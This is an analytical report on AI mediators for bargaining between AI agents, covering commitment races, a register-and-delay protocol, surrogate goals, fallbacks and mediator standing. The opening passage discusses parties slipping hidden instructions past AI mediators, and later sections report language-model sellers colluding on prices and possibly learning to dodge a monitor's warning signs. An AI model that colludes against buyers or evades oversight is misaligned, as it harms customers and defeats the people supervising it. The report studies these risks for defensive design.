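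Several copies of one model add much less protection than several independent mediators. If three independent mediators each miss a hidden instruction 10% of the time, a majority will miss it only 2.8% of the time. Three copies that fail on the same inputs will still miss it 10% of the time, and a party that finds wording that works on one copy can use it on all of them in every dispute they handle.

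Choosing models from different makers reduces this risk but may not remove it, because many models seem to prefer AI-written text. Models may also share an idea of fairness. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models set a higher threshold than people do for calling a division of resources fair. The paper warns that systems with the same strict rule might all refuse the same divisions. A firm whose deal one mediator rejected as unfair could then get the same answer from others, even if both parties would have been happy to sign.

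## Commitment races and whether a mediator could prevent them

Even a mediator that both parties trust cannot help if they have already locked in their demands. In the game of Chicken over computing time, an agent that can show it has committed to holding firm gets 7, because the other agent then gets 2 by yielding and nothing by holding firm. Each agent therefore wants to commit first. If both commit to holding firm before seeing the other's commitment, both get nothing.

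Suppose each agent must decide whether to commit without knowing what the other has done. If neither commits, they follow the mediator's plan, which gives each 5 on average. An agent that thinks the other will commit with probability q expects 7(1 − q) from committing and 2q + 5(1 − q) from waiting, so committing is better when q is below 1/2. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each commits half the time and averages 3.5, which is 1.5 less than if neither could commit. A quarter of the time, both commit and get nothing. Hammond and colleagues call the power to commit "dual-use" because it can secure a deal but also makes extortion and brinkmanship possible.

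### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo set out the general problem in 2019, in *The Commitment Races problem*. His argument concerns "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose only by the expected results of their actions and don't care how their options came about. It has five steps:

1. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate.
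2. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would hurt its reputation too much.
3. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.
4. So each wants to commit as early as possible, when it knows little about the world or the other agent.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments, and then neither can back down.

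In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give the demander. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other system uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose there are 100 hours of computing time to divide, and agent A can use all of them but agent B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each agent 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of what it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each will regard the other's demand as bullying and punish it, even though both meant only to defend themselves.

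In this argument, the agent that moves "first" is the one whose policy doesn't respond to a prediction of the other's, even if it decides later. Suppose A can run a copy of B's program before deciding what to do in Chicken. If the program always holds firm, A's best reply is to yield. B's owner can foresee this, and so has a reason to write a program that always holds firm and never inspects A. A would have done better if it had been unable to run the copy and B's owner had known that. The same holds if A fixes its policy on Monday after predicting what B will decide on Tuesday, because A is still responding to B.

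Further thought can hurt an agent that others can predict, because the longer it reasons, the more it learns about what others have committed to and the more it adapts to them. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot grow or take most of it. Both gain if they let it grow, but each wants to take it just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all gain by learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others.

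Kokotajlo described these as strong claims that he held weakly, and said he wasn't certain that the problem was a big one.

### Objections to the premises

The premise that agents give in to threats is questionable. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and the first has committed to demanding $6. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. The second agent thinks $5 each is fair, so it accepts the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then earns slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than asking for $5, however early it committed to demanding $6.

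This policy deters only an opponent that takes it into account before committing. One that commits without considering it will still demand $6, and about one time in six both will get nothing. The opponent may also sincerely believe that $6 is its fair share, and use the same policy to punish agents that insist on $5. Still, losing a sixth of the total on average is much better than an all-out fight.

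Another objection is that people seldom carry out brutal threats, so perhaps AI agents won't either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could change its own code to bind itself far more drastically than a person can, and that others would find such a commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against or care less about their reputations. And people do fight costly wars, especially where no authority keeps order.

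Real AI agents may not be consequentialists in his narrow sense. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of norms about fairness and standing up to bullies, and the more agents resist threats out of habit, the less others gain by bullying them. But a firm can instruct its agent to pursue only its own returns, as in the CoopEval experiments.

A commitment also can't influence the decisions of an agent that doesn't know about it, so an agent might protect itself by refusing to look at what others have committed to. In Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold gives the other driver no reason to throw out the steering wheel. But refusing to look is itself a commitment made in ignorance. If the other driver has thrown out the wheel anyway, the blindfold makes a crash more likely.

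*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) disputes the premise that agents are in a hurry. It argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it looks at the other's commitment and before it has used so much computation on the decision that nobody else would have enough computing power to simulate it.

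The post illustrates this with two sides that each commit to taking a share of a pie. If both claim 49%, there is no conflict. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share is below 51%. These penalties build on each other until both sides have 47%, so an overlap of 2 points destroys 6% of the pie. Without the extra penalty, a side could claim 70% at little risk, because it would still keep 49% if the claims clashed.

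The losses grow quickly with the overlap. Under the same rule, if both sides claimed 60% and were willing to leave the other 40%, each would end up with 20%. If both claimed two-thirds, neither would get anything. The scheme therefore works only if both sides guess nearly the same split.

On 13 April 2025, the day after the post appeared, its author put the chance that the solution would work at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other's threat while working out its own commitment. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that committed before that opponent could have known about the exception. The exception seems to have no downside, because it can't have encouraged such an opponent to commit. But if agents add it, those that commit early and blindly will win again. The author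 still thought the scheme might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

### What a mediator could add

Two agents may make incompatible commitments because each is slow to learn what the other has done. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group that studies conflict between AI systems), describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before learning that the demands are incompatible.

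A mediator could keep a shared record, so that the agents agree on who committed to what and when. It could require a delay before any commitment binds, which would give the agents time to find conflicts between their commitments. During the delay, it could propose a neutral outcome, such as an equal split, for them to converge on. It could also let agents make commitments that depend on each other's.

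Agents can make conditional commitments without a mediator. For example, each could commit to demanding 60% unless the other has made an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni points out that each may stick to an unconditional demand for fear that the other would exploit a conditional one by demanding more. A register helps by putting the commitments in order, so that only the later agent has to give way. It could also save the agents from revealing their strategies or source code to each other, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes may be impractical.

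### The boomerang protocol

The "boomerang" protocol combines a register with a delay. Its name comes from Chicken: a driver throws out the steering wheel, but it flies back once and the driver can catch it. The protocol has four rules:

1. A commitment binds only after a fixed period, such as one minute, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the period ends, the agent sends the register a sealed decision to keep or drop its commitment, and opens it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
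3. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own commitment binds later.
4. The later agent can offer the earlier one an exception to this rule, and the earlier agent can refuse it.

In the game over computing time, the first three rules might work like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | A registers "hold firm", to bind at 1:01 |
| 0:02 | B has not yet seen A's entry and also registers "hold firm", to bind at 1:02 |
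| 0:53 | B seals its decision: drop the commitment if A keeps its own |
| 0:55 | A seals its decision: keep the commitment |
| After 1:02 | Both open their decisions, B's commitment lapses and B yields |

B's decision to drop its commitment only if A keeps its own is safe. If A keeps its commitment, B gets 2 by dropping its own and nothing by keeping it. If A drops its commitment, B keeps its own and gets 7. A can work this out, so it keeps its commitment. A then gets 7 and B gets 2, whereas both would get nothing if both kept their commitments.

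The fourth rule lets them do better. While both commitments are still tentative, B can register a new offer to yield and pay A 1.5 if A drops "hold firm" and yields too. B also lets A make its decision depend on whether B keeps this offer. If A accepts, it gets 7.5 and B gets 4.5. A could hold out for a larger payment, so the protocol may also need a deadline for the last offer.

Many of the details are meant to prevent new races. If an agent could end its tentative period early, both would rush to do so. The decisions are secret because if agents could prove them early, both would rush to prove they were keeping their commitments. Even a sealed decision, if sent quickly, might suggest that an agent did not intend to back down, so agents may have to wait before sending one.

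Agents would still race to register, because the first to do so gets the better outcome. An agent that expected always to be second might refuse to use the register, since it might get only 2, less than the 3.5 it averages when both commit blindly. The mediator could fix this by treating all entries from the same minute as simultaneous and drawing lots for the order. Each agent would then average 4.5, or 6 if the second agent always made the offer above and the first accepted it.

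Agents could also cheat. One might announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted proxy to seal it, so that others believed it before the period ended. Another might hold firm even when it came second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Anonymity would prevent that, but would also stop honest agents from building good reputations. The protocol's biggest weakness is that agents can make commitments elsewhere. It works only if commitments on the register are easier to make or more credible than any others, perhaps because everyone already uses it or because its members penalise outside commitments.

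### When the race starts before the mediator arrives

A's owner could build A to accept only a register that always lists A first. If B's owner had not built a similar restriction into B, B might have to accept that register. If B had been built to accept only a register that always lists B first, the two agents would never agree on a register, and the race would have moved to an earlier stage.

The timing of a third party's commitment can also matter. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyses a game in which one player threatens another and a third can help the victim. The third player's help can nullify the threat if that player commits first, but not if it commits last. A mediator may likewise be unable to undo a threat that became binding before it got involved, although a mediator with no stake in the outcome differs somewhat from that third player.

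The agents would also have to bargain over which mediator to use. In the dispute over 100 hours of computing time, A would want a mediator that used the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and B would want one that used the Nash solution. Each could commit to accepting only the mediator it preferred. They could appoint another mediator to choose between the two, but then they would have to agree on that one.

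But the problem may get smaller at each stage. Without a mediator, A could demand anything from 50 to 100 hours without wasting any. Once the choice is between the two mediators, only about 17 hours are in dispute, and a coin toss would give A 58 hours and B 42 on average. A trading platform could also set a default that neither agent chose. Agents should find it easier to agree on a protocol before they know which of them will be faster, stronger or able to use more hours.

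A mediator can't serve agents that never communicate. Some of the literature on commitment races concerns "acausal" bargaining, in which agents that can't exchange messages act on predictions of each other. These agents can't write to a register or receive a proposal. They might both do what an imaginary mediator would have suggested, but only if they imagined the same mediator.

A mediator is most promising for agents that trade on a common platform, can make binding commitments only through it, and join before their owners have settled on their demands. The clinic's and dealer's agents could meet these conditions if the platform held the payment and ignored promises made elsewhere. A mediator is less promising for states, which can carry out threats without a platform, or for AI systems that can bind themselves by rewriting their own goals.

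### Making failed bargains less costly

Agents can also reduce the damage without a mediator. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, no matter how the original bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studied how players could achieve this by changing the instructions they give their representatives.

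One kind is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

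Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and be worth $200 to Alice, while the advertisements would cost Bob $400. Bob's agent gives in to threats 60% of the time.

| | Threat to run advertisements | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent gives in | Alice +$200, Bob −$300 | Alice +$200, Bob −$300 |
| Bob's agent refuses | Alice −$100, Bob −$400 | Alice −$100, Bob $0 |
| Average | Alice +$80, Bob −$340 | Alice +$80, Bob −$180 |

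Bob gains $160 on average and Alice loses nothing. Bob would still gain something, at no loss to Alice, as long as his agent gives in less than 100% of the time, so they don't have to agree on how often it should give in. To give Alice a reason to switch, Bob's agent could treat burning $99 like $100 of advertisements, which would make the harmless threat slightly cheaper for her.

Alice has to believe that Bob's agent will respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often to the harmless one, she would go back to the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could do this. Their best methods were fine-tuning and a three-step procedure. The model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites any it finds as an ordinary threat. It responds to the rewritten version in a new context that doesn't mention surrogate goals,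 because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in.

Both methods did much better than a simple prompt, and the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, so current models may follow a prompt more reliably. Alice would still need evidence that Bob's agent had the goal, which is a problem of certifying commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises, such as a promise not to take a certain action, that are easier to check because anyone observing the game can see whether a player has broken them.

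### A fallback for incompatible demands

Surrogate goals deal with threats, while *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses incompatible demands directly. In its example, two AI assistants have to choose a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, the principals don't meet and both get nothing.

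Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. Each keeps its original demand but adds a fallback, which is to choose slot 3 if their demands clash and the other program has the same fallback. If the first demands slot 1 and the second demands slot 2, each now gets a payoff of 1 instead of nothing.

Offering slot 3 as a fallback shouldn't encourage the other program to demand more, because slot 3 gives the other side no more than it would have got by conceding completely. The two programs might still name different fallbacks, which would recreate the original problem, so DiGiovanni and colleagues have each program name a set of acceptable outcomes and choose from the overlap. They prove that players will be willing to use programs that guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 1 here. The main assumption is that players don't expect others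 to punish them for offering the fallback.

That guarantee is modest. With the fallback in place, demanding one's favourite slot carries no risk, so both assistants may do so every time and get 1 each. This is only slightly better than the 0.75 they would average without the fallback in the equilibrium where both randomise. A mediator that tossed a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each an average of 2. The mediator could propose the coin toss, with the fallback limiting the damage if either side refuses.

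Fallbacks can also make a fight less destructive without preventing it. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, A demands 50% of the influence over a future AI system's values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With matching fallbacks, both still try to seize control, but B doesn't set off the device.

### What could rule out these remedies

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that early decisions could prevent this. For example, agents could lose the incentive to agree to these improvements. An agent that expects a fallback to soften any conflict may demand 60% where it would otherwise have demanded 50%, and others may foresee this and refuse to take part. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making its other bargaining commitments. If it sets its demands first, knowing that the surrogate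 goal will later protect it, it has less reason to keep them moderate.

The theory behind the fallback also has gaps. It assumes that agents commit independently, but in a race one agent may announce its commitment in order to influence the other. Agents must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni thinks the published algorithm needs changing because it offers the fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder.

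The other danger is that agents become unable to use these remedies. An early agent might make a crude commitment that binds its successors. Developers might also, for good safety reasons, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests exempting surrogate goals from this rule when the system cannot consult a human.

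The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but adds that very few people are available for this work. DiGiovanni's agenda describes the models of early 2026 as mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given plenty of background material. Agents that reason this poorly might lock in their demands without considering a fallback.

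## Effects before and outside the negotiation

Commitment races and slower kinds of preparation can start before two agents meet. A party that expects a dispute can spend money to strengthen its position, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how disputes usually end. A mediator that makes fights rarer might therefore lead parties to prepare more for them. It might also help the parties reach a deal at the expense of people outside it.

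### Arming before the talks

In *Mediation and Peace*, the parties to a dispute are strong or weak from the start. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019), each party secretly decides before the dispute whether to arm. Arming makes a party strong but costs money.

Suppose the prize is $100, a fight destroys $20 of it, a strong party beats a weak one 80% of the time, and arming costs $9. Fighting is worth $64 to a strong party against a weak one, and $40 to each of two equals. Without talks, the parties make demands and fight if these add up to more than $100. In the most peaceful equilibrium, strong parties demand $64 and weak ones $36. Two weak parties split the remainder and get $50 each, while two strong parties fight.

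An armed party that avoids a fight gets $14 more than an unarmed one would from the same opponent. A fight reduces that gain by $10, and arming costs $9, so arming breaks even when an armed party has a 50% chance of fighting. Without talks, the chance is 50% when half of all parties arm, and a quarter of disputes then end in a fight.

Now suppose direct talks allow two strong parties to settle one time in ten. If half of all parties still armed themselves, only 22.5% of disputes would end in a fight. But an armed party's risk of fighting would drop to 45%, so arming would be profitable and more parties would do it. The risk returns to 50% when 56% of parties are armed, and because more parties are armed than before, 28% of disputes end in a fight.

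The best mediator avoids this by sometimes hiding that a party is weak, as in *Mediation and Peace*. In this example, it proposes an equal split to 9% of mixed pairs. Fewer parties arm because unarmed parties do better than they would without a mediator, while armed ones get no more on average than they could by fighting.

| | Share of parties that arm | Disputes that end in a fight | Average result for each party, after arming costs |
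|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | $43.00 |
| Direct talks | 56% | 28% | $42.22 |
| Best mediator | 44% | 17% | $44.33 |

Meirowitz and colleagues prove that the ranking is the same whenever arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive and war is not too destructive. Their mediator tries only to settle the current dispute, but an institution that also tried to discourage arming could not do better unless it had its own money or information.

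The result depends on the mediator following the optimal rule and on the parties responding as the theory predicts. The students in the Columbia experiment did not respond that way. The result also depends on strength being secret. If parties could prove their strength, every pair could settle, with a strong party getting $64 from a weak one. Arming would then earn a party $14 more whatever the other did and cost $9, so both would arm and end up with $41 each. There would be no fights, but both would be worse off than with no talks. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which visible weapons can provide, and Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would increase or reduce arming.

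For AI agents, arming could mean paying for anything that mainly improves an agent's position if the talks fail. A firm might secretly prepare hundreds of lawsuits, buy enough computing time to outlast a rival in a price war, or collect damaging information about the other side. The theory fits best when preparation is hidden and costly, and when it affects what both sides would get from a fight. If AI makes such preparation almost free, the cost may be too low for the proof to apply.

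### Choosing which agent to send

A firm can also arm by choosing a different agent. The table gives all the payoffs in Madmon and Tennenholtz's contract example, where only the second firm can add the market-price tool. The first firm's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | First firm: strong model | First firm: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **Second firm: strong model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
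| **Second firm: cheap model** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Second firm: strong model and tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Second firm: cheap model and tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Each firm always does better with a cheap model, and the second firm also gains by adding the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each.

The tool mainly helps the firm that uses it take surplus from the other firm. With cheap models, the firms produce a surplus of 10, and the second firm gets 45% of it. The tool costs 0.91 and raises the surplus to only 10.24, but it increases the second firm's share to 53%. Net of that cost, the second firm gains 0.05 by using the tool, while the two firms together lose 0.67.

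If a platform bans the tool, both firms still choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. If the first firm then paid the second 0.40, they would have 4.22 and 4.25, and both would do better than with strong models.

Madmon and Tennenholtz use examples like this to argue that mediation should begin when people design their agents. By the time the agents meet, their owners have chosen the models, tools and instructions. A platform could restrict these choices, charge for some of them, recommend a combination or decide what information each designer receives. This is practical where a platform controls the tools or already charges for their use, but in open-source systems there may be nobody with that power.

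They consider two main objections. One is that markets correct themselves, so intervention may stifle innovation or cause new distortions. They reply that mediation isn't always needed, and that researchers should look for the conditions that justify it, such as unequal information or computing power. This is reasonable, but it doesn't give the platform a test it could use today to decide when mediation is justified. Their example doesn't provide one either, because they chose its numbers to illustrate the problem.

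The other objection is that some parties lose, including outsiders such as the maker of a banned tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest requiring every change to be a Pareto improvement, penalising large losses, or modelling affected outsiders as players.

Rules about which agents people may use can also be manipulated. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a "poisoned apple", a new model that changes the result even though nobody uses it. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob each choose a model to bargain for them, and a regulator picks the bargaining rules that give the fairest result. Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50. Alice then releases a new model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that score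 0.990. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 50,000 comparisons, using results from simulated games between 13 language models. Where a release helped one side and hurt the other, up to about 30% of cases were poisoned apples. Letting the regulator ban one model made them more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, for example, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. These figures don't measure how often poisoned apples occur in real markets, but a mediator that revises its rules after every release could be manipulated in the same way.

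### Agreements at other people's expense

Suppose two dealers each have an ultrasound scanner and will take no less than $8,000, and the clinic will pay up to $10,000. Competition should push the price down towards $8,000. If the dealers' agents instead use a mediator to agree on $9,900 and toss a coin to decide who makes the sale, the result is a Pareto improvement for the dealers, who each expect to gain $950, but the clinic gains only $100.

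According to Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, the most-litigated form of algorithmic collusion involves competitors that rely on a shared algorithm to collect their information and set pricing rules. A mediator that takes private reports from competing sellers and proposes prices would fit this description. In a model by Harrington, collusion raises prices more when such a third party is more efficient, so even a useful mediator needs monitoring.

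Being free to ignore a mediator's advice may not be a defence against a charge of collusion. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025) describes a case in which New Jersey hotels argued that their shared software's recommendations were non-binding. US enforcers replied that such recommendations can still facilitate collusion.

Hunold and Werner also tested this in a laboratory with 162 people. Groups of three sellers repeatedly chose prices from 1 to 10, and whoever charged least got all the customers. Some groups received no advice, while others received advice from a program that recommended 10 until somebody charged less, and then 1 for the next three rounds. Following this advice was an equilibrium, but average prices were no higher than without it. They did vary much more between sets of participants, from 1.45 to 7.96 with the program and from 2.62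 to 4.94 without it. A milder program responded to a price cut by recommending the previous round's lowest price, and prices fell below those of the groups without advice because sellers kept undercutting its recommendations.

Collusion by recommendation is therefore not easy with three human sellers, but language models can raise prices without any mediator. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly without being able to talk to each other. "Patient" agents were told to maximise long-term profit, while "short-sighted" ones prioritised immediate profit.

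| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One large and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A mediator could remove some of the obstacles that kept these prices down, for example by giving the sellers the same data or by naming a price for five sellers that couldn't agree on one. Keppo and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a mediator could do more harm where collusion is otherwise difficult.

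Having more sellers doesn't always prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies and 20 runs for each of 11 combinations. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn. Gemini sellers captured 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost customers. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. By sharing out the profits, a mediator could make this kind of collusion more attractive to the seller that sets the high price.

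The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only summaries of past results and updated their pricing plans periodically. A mediator that passes detailed price histories between sellers might therefore cause collusion even if it never proposes a price.

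*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) found that batteries in real electricity markets made similar bids when they used the same outside company's algorithm, especially if they were in the same region. This could happen without the companies intending it, since an algorithm will tend to respond to the same shortage in the same way for every client.

### Rules against collusion

Telling agents not to collude may do little. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which language models ran two firms that could each produce two goods. The models often colluded by dividing the market so that each firm mostly produced one good. The researchers compared 90 runs with no rule, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 in which a program monitored the market and punished signs of collusion. The program first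 issued a warning, then fines of 35–100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension.

| | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The small improvement with the written ban could easily be due to chance, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it. The fines worked much better, but deterrence alone doesn't explain this, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

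Those results may overstate the benefit to customers. The program checked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, and the researchers scored collusion with similar measures. Agents may partly have learned to avoid these warning signs, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Their condition for deterrence is p × S ≥ G, where p is the chance of punishment, S is the expected penalty and G is the gain from colluding. If a firm gains $1,000 from colluding and the program catches it one time in five, the penalty has to be at least $5,000. Agents that learn to hide collusion lower p, so the penalty would have to rise.

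Pressure can also make supervision less effective. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that oversight could curb collusion among language-model sellers, but urgency could sustain it even when a regulator was watching.

None of these experiments applied the rule to the mediator. A platform could require its mediator to refuse any request to discuss prices between sellers of the same product, and use attestation to show that the mediator runs this rule. Enforcing the rule with an ordinary program would be safer than giving the mediator a written instruction, since written bans worked poorly on the sellers. Sellers could still collude by dividing up customers or limiting output, so the rule would have to cover more than prices.

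### Who should have standing

A party has standing before a mediator if its interests count in the mediator's decisions. The simplest system gives standing only to the agents, because they send the reports and accept the proposals. But an agent may misunderstand its principal or accept a clause that its instructions don't cover. Giving principals standing would let them correct such mistakes, though the mediator would have to wait for people to answer. Neither system would protect the clinic from the two dealers, because both the dealers and their agents want the deal.

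Including the clinic as a player, as Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest, may not protect it either. A single sale creates a total gain of $2,000 whether the price is $8,000 or $9,900, so a mediator that maximises the total would favour the lower price only if the higher one lost sales. For instance, if another clinic would pay no more than $9,000, a price of $9,900 would lose that sale and the $1,000 gain it would have created.

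A veto for everyone affected would protect the clinic, but it would also give people harmed by ordinary competition the same power as people harmed by a lack of competition. For example, if a mediator helped one dealer sell its scanner, the other dealer would lose a customer and could veto the sale.

| Who has standing | Effect on the dealers' $9,900 agreement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | allowed | they may not represent their principals well |
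| Principals | allowed | decisions take longer |
| Everyone affected, counted in a total | blocked only if it loses sales | somebody has to estimate the outsiders' gains and losses |
| Everyone affected, with a veto | blocked | a competitor can block a good sale |
| A representative who can object to certain harms | blocked | somebody has to define the harms and choose the representative |

The last option seems the most workable for negotiations between competitors. The representative might be a regulator or an agent acting for buyers, and it could object to agreements that restrict competition but not to a rival's sale. In an ordinary sale between a clinic and a dealer, giving the two principals standing would usually be enough. Disputes between states are harder, because a settlement can harm people in both countries and in neighbouring ones, and those people may not agree on who represents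 them.

Secrecy makes any of these systems harder to run, because the encryption that keeps the clinic's price limit from the dealer could also hide an agreement between two dealers from the clinic. A representative could inspect the mediator's rule without seeing private reports, or look at the resulting prices. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes a test by Harrington for an unlawful agreement to adopt a shared pricing algorithm. If there is an agreement, the algorithm's prices rise as more firms adopt it, and firms that use it charge more on average than firms that don't. A regulator could apply a similar test to sellers that share a mediator, but only after buyers had paid the higher prices.

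Outsiders also need to know what a mediator does before they can object to it. Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", which would describe a cooperation system's requirements, guarantees, test results and known failures, much as model cards do for AI models. A mediator's card could also list who might lose from the agreements the mediator helps make.
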